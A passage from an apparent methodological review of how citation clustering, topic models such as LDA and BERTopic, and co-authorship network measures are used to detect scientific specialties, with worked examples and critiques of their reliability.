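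Louvain can also produce disconnected communities, a fault separate from the resolution limit. When a node that holds a community together moves to another one, the nodes left behind can end up in two pieces with no links between them. Because Louvain moves only one node at a time, it may never separate the pieces. Traag and colleagues tested six large networks and found that up to 25 per cent of Louvain's communities were badly connected, meaning that splitting them would raise the score, and up to 16 per cent were disconnected. In the Web of Science network, more than 5 per cent were disconnected after one run. An analyst who named such a community after its most cited papers would give one name to groups that never cite each other.

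Their Leiden algorithm adds a step between Louvain's two. Within each community, the nodes start alone again and merge only with nodes in that community that they are well connected to. The resulting subgroups, rather than whole communities, become the nodes of the smaller network, so a subgroup can still leave its community. Leiden guarantees that every community is connected. With enough repeated runs, it reaches a division in which moving any part of a community elsewhere would not raise the score. It was also more than 11 times faster than Louvain in its first run on the Web of Science network. But Leiden improves only the search, so an analyst who uses it to maximise modularity still faces the resolution limit, and one who uses it with the Constant Potts Model still has to choose γ.

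### Infomap and stochastic block models

Two other approaches define a community differently and do not require the analyst to set the number of communities. Rosvall and Bergstrom (2007) introduced one of them, Infomap, in *Maps of random walks on complex networks reveal community structure*. Infomap follows a walker who moves between nodes along randomly chosen links, and looks for the division of the network that allows the shortest description of the walk. If the walker tends to stay within a group for a long time, short node labels can be reused in every group, just as many towns can have a High Street. In their 25-node example, this cut the description from 4.50 to 3.05 bits per step.

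Rosvall and Bergstrom applied Infomap to 6,128 journals and about 6.4 million citations and got 88 groups, from molecular biology with 723 journals to the study of friction with 7. They left out *Science*, *Nature* and *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* because multidisciplinary journals make separate fields look closely connected. Small and Griffith had removed methods papers for much the same reason. Ten of the 88 groups were in the social sciences, but when Rosvall and Bergstrom mapped the social science journals on their own, they got 54. Infomap doesn't require a preset number of groups, but its result also depended on which other journals were included.

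A stochastic block model generates a network by assigning each node to a group and linking nodes with probabilities that depend on their groups. The analyst looks for the groups and probabilities that would make the observed network most likely. Adding groups always improves the fit, so to choose their number from the data, the analyst either penalises extra groups or hides some of the links and keeps the model that best predicts them.

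That number may not be the number of specialties, however, because these models group nodes with similar patterns of links, even if the nodes do not link to each other. Methods papers that every field cites could form one group. Choosing a model by prediction can also go wrong. In *Learning Multi-Order Block Structure in Higher-Order Networks*, Nakajima, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) hid some links and used predictions of them to decide whether pairs and larger sets of nodes follow the same pattern of grouping. On artificial networks built with a single pattern, this procedure gave the right answer in only 47 per cent of cases. In the rest, it treated chance differences as additional structure.

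### High scores and rival divisions

Modularity can also be high in a network with no communities. Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral (2004), in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, considered a network of 200 nodes where each pair has a 2 per cent chance of a link, giving about 400 links. An arbitrary division into seven equal groups would have about 8 links inside each. The best division has about 36 inside each, so its modularity is 7 × 36 / 400 − 1/7, or about 0.49. Fortunato and Barthélemy wrote that a value above 0.3 or 0.4 is usually a clear sign of communities.

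The modularity formula subtracts the score a given division would be expected to get by chance, but the analyst has picked the best of a very large number of divisions. Guimerà and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the result with the highest modularity found in random networks. Good and colleagues showed that maximum modularity also approaches 1 as a network gains more communities, so the value for a whole database can't be compared with the value for a young field. The 0.395 in the six-paper example, which is based on ten co-citations, is not evidence of real communities.

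Even in a network that has communities, other divisions have almost the same modularity as the best one. With 20 groups of equal size, merging two of them lowers modularity by at most 0.005. The number of ways to make such mergers at least doubles with each additional group, and is more than 500,000 for 20 groups. These high-scoring divisions can differ in important ways. When Good and colleagues compared such divisions of a bacterium's metabolic network, almost half of the difference between them involved the two largest communities.

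A common check is to run Louvain several times and see whether the communities recur. On the same network, Louvain's results resembled each other more than the high-scoring divisions found by a broader search did. Agreement between runs may therefore show only that the algorithm keeps searching among similar divisions.

### One literature, many maps

The choice of clustering method greatly affects the results on real citation data. Šubelj, van Eck and Waltman (2015), in *Clustering Scientific Publications Based on Citation Relations*, ran 30 methods on Web of Science networks, one of which contained 32,628 papers from library and information science. Van Eck and Waltman work in scientometrics, the quantitative study of science, and they examined how each method grouped the papers in that field.

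| Method | Clusters in the whole network | Treatment of scientometrics |
|---|---|---|
| Graclus, which cuts a network into a preset number of clusters | about 650 | Work on the h-index, a measure of a researcher's citations, in four clusters |
| BPA, in which nodes adopt their neighbours' labels | 1,002 | Nearly the whole subject in one cluster of 3,808 papers |
| Infomap | 1,871 | 14 clusters of at least 50 papers, mostly on recognisable topics |
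| OSLOM, which uses statistical tests | 1,914 | Web-based measures and patents each in two clusters |

Graclus split a single topic across four clusters, while BPA merged an entire subject into one cluster, even though it produced more clusters overall. BPA produced a few huge clusters and many tiny ones, so the total number of clusters is a poor guide to the scale of a map.

The two experts accepted one of the four h-index clusters, on the mathematics of the measure, as a separate topic, but saw no reason for the other three to be separate. They liked Infomap's results best, though often about a quarter of the papers in its smaller clusters had little to do with the main topic. Louvain with γ set to 10 seemed to have a suitable scale, but some of its larger clusters mixed topics that shared a country or region, such as China or Africa.

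They preferred Infomap partly for the scale of its clusters. They were looking for topics, so they rejected BPA's large cluster, although they thought it properly separated scientometrics from the rest of the field. That cluster may be better for someone looking for specialties, because researchers who study the h-index and those who study peer review publish in the same journals and could well regard each other as colleagues.

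In *Clustering scientific publications*, Vu and Koch (2025) clustered 698,135 papers in mathematics and operations research. Louvain and Leiden found little clear structure with default settings. After some tuning, Vu and Koch chose Leiden with a γ of 0.05, which gave 30 clusters. Two of these held 99.87 per cent of the papers, one with 94 per cent of the mathematics papers and the other with 95 per cent of those in operations research. This good match with the database's subject categories shows that the algorithm can recover a known boundary. But the two large clusters are disciplines, and Vu and Koch leave open whether the other 28, with between 8 and 166 papers each, are small specialties or accidents of the data.

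The value of γ alone is also a poor guide to cluster size. Sjögårde and Ahlgren used 0.05 as the finest of their six settings for the Constant Potts Model, but in Vu and Koch's network the same value produced two clusters the size of disciplines.

### What a number of specialties can mean

The number of communities found in a citation network depends on the scale, which either the analyst chooses or the formula determines. Others can check the claim that a network has 500 communities at a given setting, but the claim that a field has 500 specialties needs evidence from outside the network that people recognise each other as colleagues at that scale and not at the one above or below. Two counts are comparable only if the analyst used the same type of link, weighting, score and resolution parameter γ for both. Even then, counts based on modularity may not be comparable, because growth elsewhere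 in the database can change them.

Publishing several nested levels avoids relying on a single setting. Good and colleagues point out that a hierarchy has a good division at each level rather than one correct division overall. Together, the maps of library and information science look like such a hierarchy, in which the whole field contains scientometrics, which contains work on the h-index, which contains work on the index's mathematics. The seemingly contradictory results of rival methods may partly reflect different levels of the same structure.

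Dividing a network at several levels can also recover groups that a single division misses. *Scalable detection of statistically significant communities and hierarchies, using message-passing for modularity* (2014) tested an algorithm that splits a network and then splits the parts again. On a ring of 24 five-node cliques, the first round merged several cliques, as expected from the resolution limit. The second round separated all of them in each of three runs.

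In practice, communities found in separate runs at different values of γ seldom nest neatly, since papers grouped together at a fine setting may be in different communities at a coarse one. Some algorithms force the levels to nest, but they give every small group exactly one parent, which does not suit the overlapping topics that Havemann and colleagues describe. A new specialty that draws on two disciplines belongs under both, but a nested map will place it only under the one it has stronger links to, even if the difference is slight.

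## Topics found in text

A paper's words are available on the day it appears, while citations to it take months or years to build up. Words can also connect papers whose authors have never heard of each other. Bibliometricians therefore look for specialties in titles, abstracts and keywords as well as in reference lists. Since the 1980s they have gone from counting pairs of keywords to comparing whole abstracts with neural networks. Vocabulary has remained a difficulty throughout, because unrelated researchers may use the same words and researchers working on the same problem may use different ones.

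### Words that appear together

Callon, Courtial and colleagues (1983) introduced co-word analysis in *From translations to problematic networks*. The analyst links two keywords whenever they appear on the same paper, then looks for clusters of linked words. He (1999), in *Knowledge Discovery Through Co-Word Analysis*, reviews the formulas for the strength of a link. If $C_i$ and $C_j$ are the numbers of papers with each keyword, and $C_{ij}$ is the number with both, two of the measures are the inclusion index $I$ and the equivalence index $E$:

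$$I_{ij} = \frac{C_{ij}}{\min(C_i, C_j)} \qquad\qquad E_{ij} = \frac{C_{ij}^2}{C_i C_j}$$

Suppose "fish culture" appears on 40 papers, "induced breeding" on 10, and both on 9. The inclusion index is 9 / 10 = 0.9, because nearly every paper on induced breeding is also about fish culture. The equivalence index is 9² / (40 × 10) = 0.20, because most papers on fish culture are not about induced breeding.

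Analysts describe each cluster by its density, the strength of the links among its own words, and its centrality, the strength of its links to other clusters. Qin He writes that a dense cluster on the edge of the map indicates an active social group. Keywords are weak evidence for this, especially since in the early studies database staff chose them, not the authors. An indexer who always files "oyster culture" together with "mollusc culture" creates a strong link between them, even if oyster researchers don't see the two as closely related. In maps of aquaculture research, the average number of links per keyword rose from 2.33 in 1979 to 2.95 in 1981. He takes this as a possible sign that the field was starting to integrate, but a change in the indexers' habits could also have caused the rise.

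This "indexer effect" is worst for new specialties, because an indexer's word list may not yet have a term for them. Taking words directly from the text avoids the problem, but titles and abstracts contain many more words than a keyword list, and many of those words have several meanings.

### Latent Dirichlet allocation

Latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which Blei, Ng and Jordan (2003) introduced, is the most widely used topic model, a type of statistical model that describes each document as a mixture of topics. It allows for words with several meanings and papers with several subjects. Blei's *Introduction to Probabilistic Topic Models* explains LDA as an imaginary process for writing documents. Each topic is a probability distribution over words, and each document has its own distribution over topics. To produce a word, the process draws a topic from the document's distribution and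 then a word from that topic. The model does not use word order.

An invented example has five words and two topics. In genomics, "alignment" means lining up stretches of DNA to compare them, while in AI it means making a system pursue the goals people intend.

| Word | Probability in the genomics topic | Probability in the AI topic |
|---|---|---|
| sequence | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| genome | 0.3 | 0 |
| alignment | 0.2 | 0.2 |
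| model | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| reward | 0 | 0.3 |

The probability of a word $w$ in a document $d$ is

$$p(w \mid d) = \sum_k \theta_{d,k} \, \beta_{k,w}$$

where $\theta_{d,k}$ is the share of topic $k$ in the document and $\beta_{k,w}$ is the probability of the word in that topic. In a document that is 80 per cent genomics and 20 per cent AI, the probability of "alignment" is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.20. Genomics contributes 0.16 of this, so when the word appears, there is an 80 per cent chance that it belongs to genomics. In a document with the opposite mixture, it would probably belong to AI. The probability of "model" in the first document is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.16, and half comes from each topic, so that word could equally well belong to either.

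Topic-modelling algorithms infer topics from the documents alone. A common method, Gibbs sampling, starts by assigning every word a random topic. It then draws a new topic for each word in turn, favouring topics that are already common in the document and often assigned to that word. In a document that reads "genome sequence alignment", if the first two words are assigned to a genomics topic, "alignment" is more likely to be assigned to it too.

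The analyst chooses the number of topics. Blei used 100 for 17,000 articles from the journal *Science* and 20 for the *Yale Law Journal*. One way to choose is to fit models with different numbers of topics to part of the collection and see which best predicts the words in the rest, but Blei sees no technical reason why the model that predicts best should also have the most understandable topics. Some later models infer the number from the data. *A comparison of citation-based clustering and topic modeling for science mapping* used 40 topics for a map of cardiovascular research, after an expert examined results for between 10 and 200. The number of topics is therefore no more reliable than the number of citation clusters as a count of specialties.

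LDA also ignores publication dates, whereas dynamic topic models let the words of each topic change gradually from one period to the next. In a model of *Science* from 1880 to 2002, the leading words of one topic included "molecules" and "atoms" in 1880, and "quantum" and "electron" in 2000. This continuity is partly a result of the model's design, because the number of topics is fixed and each topic runs through the whole period. Quantum physics could appear only as a change in an old topic, which is a serious drawback for detecting new specialties.

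Fitting a separate model to each period allows new topics to appear, but the analyst must then decide which topics in one period continue those of another. Shadrova points out in *Topic models do not model topics* that authors use many terms for something new before they settle on a few. A topic model may sort these rival terms into different topics, so a field can appear to branch out when its members are only disagreeing about names.

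### Clusters of embeddings

LDA learns which words go together only from the collection it analyses. An embedding, a list of hundreds of numbers that represents a text, usually comes from a neural network that has already learned from a much larger body of text. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" can therefore have similar embeddings even if no paper in the collection uses both terms. Analysts usually measure similarity by the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. For the short lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the cosine is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 0.96.

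Two popular programs, Top2Vec (2020) and BERTopic (2022), find topics by computing an embedding for each document, compressing it to a few dimensions, and locating regions where documents lie close together. Each dense region becomes a topic, which the program labels with characteristic words. BERTopic users can switch to a newer embedding model without changing the other steps.

Neither program needs a preset number of topics, but the analyst still sets the minimum cluster size. Clustering also leaves documents in sparse regions without a topic, and these documents may well include the first few papers of a new specialty. *A comparison of citation-based clustering and topic modeling for science mapping* cites several studies that found embedding topics harder to interpret than LDA topics.

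### What a topic is

The word "topic" means something different in each of these methods.

| Method | What a topic is | Topics per paper | What sets the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-word analysis | A set of keywords that often appear on the same papers | Several, through its keywords | The minimum link strength and the maximum cluster size |
| LDA | A probability distribution over words | Several, in different proportions | The number of topics |
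| BERTopic and Top2Vec | A dense region of similar texts | Usually one | The minimum cluster size |

None of these is a topic as Havemann and colleagues define it, a shared focus that gives researchers a common frame for posing problems. Shadrova illustrates the gap with two invented sentences, one about the Queen of Narnia stepping down and one about the Queen of England doing so. The wording is nearly identical, but the first sentence belongs to fantasy and the second to politics.

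Papers can also share wording without sharing a research programme. In the cardiovascular study, LDA found a topic on clinical trials, while citation clustering spread the same papers across several clusters. Researchers who test different drugs all write about patients, doses and placebos, but they don't necessarily read each other's work. A topic like this describes a method or a type of paper rather than a specialty.

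A topic model can tell two uses of a word apart when the surrounding words differ. This makes "alignment" in genomics easy to separate from "alignment" in AI. Within machine learning, the word can also mean matching images with their captions. These two uses are harder to separate because papers on both AI alignment and image-caption matching contain words such as "model", "training" and "data". An analyst who searches for "alignment" and then fits a small number of topics could easily get a topic that mixes the two.

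In the opposite case, one problem goes by two names, as happened with LDA. Blei notes that population geneticists independently invented the same probabilistic model, which they used to infer people's ancestral populations from their genes. Populations correspond to topics in this version, and individuals to documents. A topic model would probably put the two founding papers far apart, since one is about genes and the other about words. A citation can still connect them, as Blei's reference to the geneticists does. But sharing a model did not make geneticists and text analysts one specialty.

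### Topics that change from run to run

The United Kingdom's 2014 assessment of university research collected 6,638 case studies of the research's effects on society, and a team sorted them into topics with LDA for an official report. Hecking and Leydesdorff (2018) report in *Topic Modelling of Empirical Text Corpora* that they asked the team to help replicate these topics. The team replied that this would be practically impossible, partly because the random starting point might be unknown.

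Hecking and Leydesdorff fitted their own models. They removed 50 of the case studies, then 100, and so on up to 1,000, and checked how many of the leading words in each new topic also appeared in the best-matching original topic. Removing only 50 documents, less than 1 per cent, could produce very different topics. They ran the same test on principal component analysis, an older technique that groups words whose frequencies rise and fall together. Its results were much more stable. In most cases, its worst match was better than LDA's best.

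It is unclear how much of LDA's instability came from the missing documents. Hecking and Leydesdorff fixed the random starting point, so the same collection always gave the same topics. But when the collection changes, the algorithm makes different random choices even from the same starting point, so some of the difference in topics may be the usual variation between runs. They also compared repeated runs of an eight-topic model and found that the leading words varied while the overall classification stayed much the same. However, they used a different measure, which makes the two effects hard to compare.

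A group that vanishes when the analyst either drops 50 papers or restarts the program is weak evidence that a specialty exists. Shadrova cites a similar result, in which adding 10 texts to a collection of more than 3,000 German constitutional court decisions greatly changed the topics.

LDA also did badly on small collections. In *Co-word Maps and Topic Modeling*, Leydesdorff and Nerghes (2015) compared it with co-word maps on the 26 paragraphs of a manifesto about research metrics, and then on 687 records about a university ranking. In the second test, LDA put "university", "ranking" and "Leiden", the name of the ranking, in different topics. The word groups from LDA and the co-word map had an association of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, which was not statistically significant. Leydesdorff and Nerghes call the two results "significantly different", but the lack of a significant association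 does not establish a significant difference.

The comparison also put LDA at a disadvantage. The 687 records had about seven usable words each, which gave the topic model very little context, and Leydesdorff and Nerghes kept the program's default settings. They acknowledge that their design may have favoured co-word maps. On the manifesto, LDA's groups of paragraphs matched those from an older statistical method, although its groups of words did not. A topic model may therefore sort documents reasonably well even when its word lists look incoherent.

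### What defenders say

Social scientists have used topic models for two decades without agreeing on how to validate them. Many read the top words of each topic and judge whether they make sense together. This is a weak test, because people can find a theme in almost any ten words. Others compare the topics with hand-labelled documents, or check whether a topic becomes more common when outside events suggest it should.

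Defenders of topic models reply that a single standard would be a mistake because the models are exploratory tools and have no single correct answer. The best topics for sorting documents may not be the best for following a theme over time. Some also argue that separate runs give different interpretations of the same texts and so do not contradict each other. Leydesdorff and Nerghes object that this does not show that any interpretation is valid.

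The defenders' argument is convincing when the purpose is to find papers worth reading. It does not support a claim that a specialty exists, since that claim is about people and should not depend on which run the analyst picked. If a topic appears in only one run out of five, the analyst needs other evidence that its authors form a group.

Topic models such as LDA do have strengths. Hecking and Leydesdorff found in a test that the leading words of LDA's topics were more likely to occur in the same documents than those of principal component analysis, and they recommend LDA for organising large, fixed collections. LDA also works on texts without reference lists, such as summaries of research grants. In the cardiovascular study, some LDA topics were about unhealthy lifestyles and psychological stress as causes of disease, while the citation clusters mostly reflected research on how the body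 works. A health ministry may well find the LDA topics more useful.

### Topics and citation clusters compared

The cardiovascular study covered 433,642 papers from 2010 to 2020 and compared its 40 LDA topics with 142 citation clusters. Most topics and clusters overlapped by less than 20 per cent. In just a few cases, more than a third of a topic's papers fell in one cluster, or more than a third of a cluster's papers fell in one topic.

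The different numbers of groups explain some of this mismatch. With 142 clusters and 40 topics, there are about 3.5 clusters per topic, so even a topic that matched its clusters perfectly would have only about 28 per cent of its papers in each cluster. LDA also divides each paper among several topics, which lowers the overlap further. But these two factors probably do not explain all of the mismatch, because no cluster had half of its content in a single topic, although the clusters were smaller on average than the topics.

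The two methods also divided the same subjects differently. Citation clustering put medical imaging in one cluster, while LDA had separate topics for electrocardiograms, X-ray images of the coronary arteries and magnetic resonance imaging, presumably because each technique has its own vocabulary. LDA had one broad topic for catheter treatments, while citation clustering separated vascular surgery, dialysis access and the repair of heart defects in children. The study concludes that citation clusters are better at showing small scientific communities, but it bases this on the clusters' subjects, not on any contact between the researchers in them.

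*Topic Is Not Agenda* (Yoo, 2026) tested newer embedding models on a much larger collection. Yoo combined direct citation, bibliographic coupling and co-citation in one network of 3.58 million papers from eight areas of science, and divided it at two levels using the Leiden algorithm and the Constant Potts Model. The coarse level had 73,477 communities, which Yoo calls sub-fields, and the fine level had 328,738, which Yoo calls research agendas. Yoo then took 200,000 papers from each area, 1.6 million in all, and used four embedding models to compare their titles and abstracts and find each paper's nearest neighbours in its area.

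| | In the same sub-field | In the same narrow community |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest paper | 61–68% | 36–44% |
| Ten nearest papers | 45–52% | 15–21% |
| Two papers chosen at random | 0.16–2.63% | 0.009–0.046% |

All four models did far better than chance, but about eight of the ten nearest papers came from a different narrow community. SPECTER2 was the weakest, although it was trained using citations between papers. A Qwen3 model more than ten times as large raised the share in the same narrow community by only about 3 percentage points.

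The figures for the ten nearest papers probably understate how well embeddings perform. Yoo describes them as shares of all ten neighbours, but the formula in the paper counts only the tenth, which is less likely to match than the closer ones. Many of the narrow communities are also too small to supply ten neighbours. Their average size, excluding single papers, was 19, and the 1.6 million papers were less than half of the network. A paper in an average community would therefore have about 8 fellow members among them, so even a perfect embedding could not fill all ten places. This limit matters much less for the single nearest paper, which was still in a different narrow community more than half the time.

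Biomedicine had the lowest match at the fine level, 8 to 12 per cent, and physics the highest, 23 to 32 per cent. Yoo's word counts showed that biomedical communities had the most vocabulary of their own, about 22 per cent, against 6 per cent in physics, so the embeddings seem to have given these distinguishing words too little weight. This counts against Yoo's initial explanation, that biomedical papers reuse words such as "receptor" and "pathway" for very different work. Yoo suggests that the models have trouble with the names of specific things, such as two different cancer drugs. New specialties often form around such things, like a newly discovered protein.

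Yoo also tried ranking search results by citations. For 80 descriptions of research agendas, this put a paper from the right community first 59.6 per cent of the time, compared with 50.6 per cent for the best embedding. But the communities were themselves defined by citations, so the test favoured this method. The same is true of the main results, which treat citation communities as the standard. Yoo acknowledges that these communities are only a proxy for research agendas, and checked them by reading the neighbours of just 16 papers.

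One of those 16 papers was about ultraviolet light from a class of young stars. Its ten nearest neighbours by text were all about the same class of stars, but only one was in the same narrow citation community. The others used X-rays, infrared light or other techniques, and Yoo places them in separate research programmes. But astronomers who observe the same stars with different instruments may well meet at the same conferences and referee each other's papers. If they do, the text neighbours represented the specialty better than the narrow citation communities did.

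## Co-authorship networks

Unlike citations and shared vocabulary, co-authorship links people, most of whom know each other. Of the data in a publication record, it therefore comes closest to showing that the members of a cluster recognise each other as colleagues. But it misses the many colleagues who never write together, and it links some co-authors who have never spoken.

### From papers to links

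In a co-authorship network, the nodes are authors, and a link joins any two who have written a paper together. A paper with $n$ authors adds $n(n-1)/2$ links, one for each pair, so a two-author paper adds one link and a ten-author paper adds 45. In *Who is the best connected scientist?*, Newman built such networks from papers from 1995 to 1999. One high-energy physics paper had 1,681 authors, which gives about 1.4 million links.

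To stop papers with many authors from dominating the network, Newman gives each link from an $n$-author paper a weight of $1/(n-1)$, as if every author divided their time equally among their co-authors. The ten-author paper's 45 links then have a weight of 1/9 each, for a total of 5 instead of 45. Each author's nine links add up to 1, the same weight as the single link in a two-author paper. When two people write several papers together, the weights are added, so papers with two, three and four authors would give them a link of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 ≈ 1.83.

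The correction makes some links weaker but removes none, so it has no effect on which authors a chain of links connects.

### Six measures

Suppose A, B and C write a paper together, C and D write another, D and E a third, and F and G a fourth. A, B and C are physicists, and the other four are biologists. The network has seven authors and six links.

| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
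| Giant component | The largest set of authors who can all reach one another through links | 5 of 7 authors, or 71% |
| Clustering coefficient | The share of pairs of an author's co-authors who have also written together | 0.5 |
| Path length | The average number of links on the shortest path between two authors in the giant component | 1.7 |
| Betweenness centrality | The number of shortest paths between other authors that run through an author | 4 for C, 3 for D, 0 for the rest |
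| Assortativity | The correlation between the numbers of co-authors at the two ends of a link | 0.33 |
| Homophily | The share of links that join authors of the same kind | 5 of 6, or 83% |

A large giant component suggests that most people in a field are in contact, at least through intermediaries, but it doesn't show that they form one specialty. *The Complex Network of Evolutionary Computation Authors* describes it as a healthy sign that the component holds over two-thirds of that community. In Newman's biomedical database, the giant component held 1.4 million people, 93 per cent of all authors, which is far too many for one specialty. A modest share is not evidence against a specialty either. Dahal and Seleson (2026), in *The Evolution of the Peridynamics Community in Its First Quarter Century*, mapped research on peridynamics, a theory used to model how materials fracture. After 25 years,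 the giant component held only about half of the field's authors, and the next largest component had 42 people.

Clustering can be high because people meet through shared colleagues, or because papers have several authors, since a single three-author paper creates a triangle of links. The only triangle in the example comes from such a paper. In peridynamics the clustering coefficient rose from 0.69 in 2016 to 0.81 in 2024, but teams also grew over those years, so the rise may not mean that the community became closer. Papers with five or more authors made up 13 per cent of the total up to 2019 and 29 per cent after that.

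Short paths between scientists suggest that news of a result travels quickly. The average path in Newman's networks ranged from 4.0 to 9.7 links. Random networks also have short paths, because the number of people within reach multiplies at each step. Newman, for example, had 26 co-authors, who had 623 further co-authors in total. Large teams shorten paths further, so experimentalists had the shortest average paths to everyone else.

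An author with high betweenness may be the person who connects two groups. *Betweenness Centrality as a Driver of Preferential Attachment* (Abbasi, Hossain and Leydesdorff, 2011) examines research on steel structures and argues that such authors also attract new co-authors. But the shortest paths used to calculate betweenness can run through work on another subject. For example, Duncan Watts and the physicist László Barabási both studied networks and knew each other well, yet the shortest path between them in Newman's data ran partly through a paper on spin glasses, a kind of disordered magnet.

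Assortativity is positive when well-connected authors tend to write with each other. This can suggest that a specialty has a core, but differences in group size alone can also produce it, as Newman and Park show in *Why social networks are different from other types of networks*. Everyone on a ten-author paper is linked to nine people who also have at least nine co-authors, even if none of them is important in the field.

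Homophily, here the tendency of authors to work with others from their own discipline, can show whether newcomers from another discipline work with the established members of a specialty or only with each other. But the share of links within a discipline depends heavily on group sizes. If 95 per cent of authors are physicists, about 90 per cent of links will join people from the same discipline even when everyone picks co-authors at random.

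### Two null models

Label shuffling corrects for group size. The analyst keeps the network fixed, reassigns the discipline labels at random, and repeats this many times. In the example, there are 35 ways to choose which three of the seven authors are the physicists. On average, 43 per cent of the links then join people of the same discipline. Only 2 of the 35 ways reach the observed 83 per cent, so chance alone would produce a share that high about 6 per cent of the time. Even a result unlikely to arise by chance would not show that discipline causes the links, since physicists may write together because they work in the same building.

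A degree-preserving null model, the kind used to calculate modularity, cuts every link in half and rejoins the halves at random, so each author keeps the same number of links. Comparing the real network with the randomised ones tests whether a property such as path length is unusual for a network with those numbers of co-authors. *Configuring Random Graph Models with Fixed Degree Sequences* (Fosdick, Larremore and colleagues, 2016) traces the idea to 1938, when Jacob Moreno and Helen Jennings asked 26 girls at a training school to name their preferred dining partners and compared the answers with seven randomised networks.

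The randomisation method can change the result. For example, suppose two authors have two links each and two others have one. If the analyst cuts each link in half and lets the halves rejoin in any way, including linking an author to themselves, all four authors end up connected in 8 of the 15 possible pairings. If the analyst forbids self-links and repeated links, they are always connected. Fosdick and colleagues reached substantially different conclusions about three real datasets depending on such choices.

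Like co-citation links, co-authorship links form in groups, because each paper links every pair of its authors. Randomly rewiring the links one at a time destroys most of the resulting triangles, so nearly any real co-authorship network will look highly clustered by comparison. A fairer null model shuffles authors among papers, keeping the number of authors on each paper and the number of papers by each author. Ecologists shuffle species among islands in the same way. Newman reports that a random model allowing for group papers accounts for about half of the clustering in his networks. The rest needs a social explanation, such as introductions by a shared co-author.

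### Fields that join up

In *Scientific discovery and topological transitions in collaboration networks*, Bettencourt, Kaiser and Kaur (2009) followed eight fields and had experts check the papers collected for each. They argued that a field's formation is visible in its co-authorship network. At first the network contains only small, separate teams. As the field takes shape, these teams join into a giant component that contains most of the authors and links.

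The networks also became denser, in that the average author had more links as the field grew. The number of links $E$ rose with the number of authors $N$ according to

$$E = A N^{\alpha}$$

where $A$ is a constant and α is the densification exponent. If α is 1, links grow in proportion to authors. If it is above 1, doubling the authors multiplies the links per author by $2^{\alpha-1}$. The figures below come from the project report behind the paper, *The dynamics of scientific discovery* by Bettencourt and Kaiser (2008); the last column follows from the exponents.

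| Field | Papers | Authors | α | Change in links per author when authors double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmological inflation | 5,135 | 3,410 | 1.38 | +30% |
| String theory | 9,766 | 25,022 | 1.36 | +28% |
| Cosmic strings | 2,443 | 2,292 | 1.21 | +16% |
| Quantum computing | 8,946 | 7,518 | 1.21 | +16% |
| Carbon nanotubes | 30,521 | 25,464 | 1.17 | +13% |
| Scrapie and prions | 11,074 | 14,620 | 1.12 | +9% |
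| H5N1 influenza | 604 | 1,281 | 1.05 | +4% |
| Cold fusion | 871 | 1,637 | 0.99 | −1% |

The co-authorship network in cold fusion, the claimed production of nuclear fusion at room temperature, neither densified nor formed a giant component. The network in quantum computing did not densify until about 1995, when the field acquired a common conceptual framework. Bettencourt and his colleagues concluded that shared concepts and techniques make wide collaboration possible, and that "pathological" fields never reach this stage.

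The original study included only one pathological field, cold fusion. Its exponent, with a margin of error of 0.02, is also close to that of H5N1 influenza research, with a margin of 0.03, which is not considered pathological. The follow-up study, *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition* (Bettencourt and Kaiser, 2015), left out cold fusion, so it could not test whether the method separates failures from successes. It covered nine fields and found that their co-authorship networks all became connected in a similar way. Its H5N1 collection had 86,885 papers instead of 604, and its carbon nanotube collection was less than half its earlier size, yet both exponents were the same as before. Either the exponent hardly depends on which papers the analyst collects, or the published exponents and paper counts come from different datasets.

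*Scale-free identity* (2024) notes that a giant component appears in a random network once nodes average one link each. In the fields in the 2015 study, it appeared only at averages between 1.65 and 4.01. Higher averages are to be expected if many links stay inside teams, because a four-author paper gives each author three links without connecting the team to anyone else.

These changes can have causes other than shared concepts. Growing teams raise the number of links per author even if the teams never mix. The 2008 report suggests that postdoctoral researchers connect distant groups as they move from job to job, which would make the transition partly an effect of the academic labour market. It also cites evidence that a preprint archive and the US patent system go through similar transitions, although neither is a single field. Bettencourt and Kaiser therefore called the transition probably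 necessary, but not sufficient, for a breakthrough.

*Indicators of Failed Information Epidemics in the Scientific Journal Literature* (Ackermann, 2006) lists a rise in the number of authors per paper as a sign of failed fields, with cold fusion as one of its two cases. So more collaboration within teams is not enough to establish a field.

The largest later test found the transition in fewer than half of its topics. Citron and Way (2018), in *Network assembly of scientific communities of varying size and specificity*, used LDA to sort 189,000 preprints in condensed matter physics into 50 topics and built a co-authorship network for each. In 22 topics, a giant component formed and then became dense, so that paths grew shorter. Another 17 had a loose, treelike component, and their table lists the remaining 11 as having none. Randomly chosen groups of papers produced very different networks,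 so the topics did gather people who worked together. One of the 11 was a false topic, which the co-authorship network correctly did not confirm. It consisted of review articles that shared words such as "review" and "discuss" but no research problem.

Size may explain part of the pattern. The 11 scattered topics had 60 to 754 papers each, while the 22 dense ones had 450 to 2,677. Database coverage also mattered. Research on Bose-Einstein condensates, a state of matter near absolute zero, had a dense giant component among its 1,020 preprints but none among the 105 papers that the Web of Science filed under condensed matter. Research on the mechanical properties of materials had one in the Web of Science but not among the preprints. An analyst with only one of these databases would have drawn the wrong conclusion about one of the two subjects.

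Most of these studies also treat links as permanent. When Citron and Way deleted links that authors had not renewed within two or five years, many giant components formed much more slowly or not at all. Quantum computing still had a giant component with the five-year limit, which is better evidence of an active community than a component that depends on twenty-year-old papers.

### Hard cases

In fields where people work alone, the co-authorship network has almost no links. The Belgian mathematician Lucien Godeaux wrote 644 papers, 643 of them by himself, and no chain of co-authors connects him to Paul Erdős, who had a very large number of co-authors. Mathematicians averaged about 1.5 authors per paper at the time of Newman's study. They can read, referee and cite each other for decades without being linked in the network, so the absence of a giant component is weak evidence about whether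 they form a specialty.

Large laboratories cause the opposite error. Authors in Newman's high-energy physics database had an average of 173 co-authors in five years, more people than anyone could know well. Weighting makes these links appropriately weak, but measures that ignore weights count each one as a working relationship. Dahal and Seleson limited this problem by counting only each paper's first ten authors, which affected six of their 2,761 papers. In particle physics, the same rule would exclude most authors.

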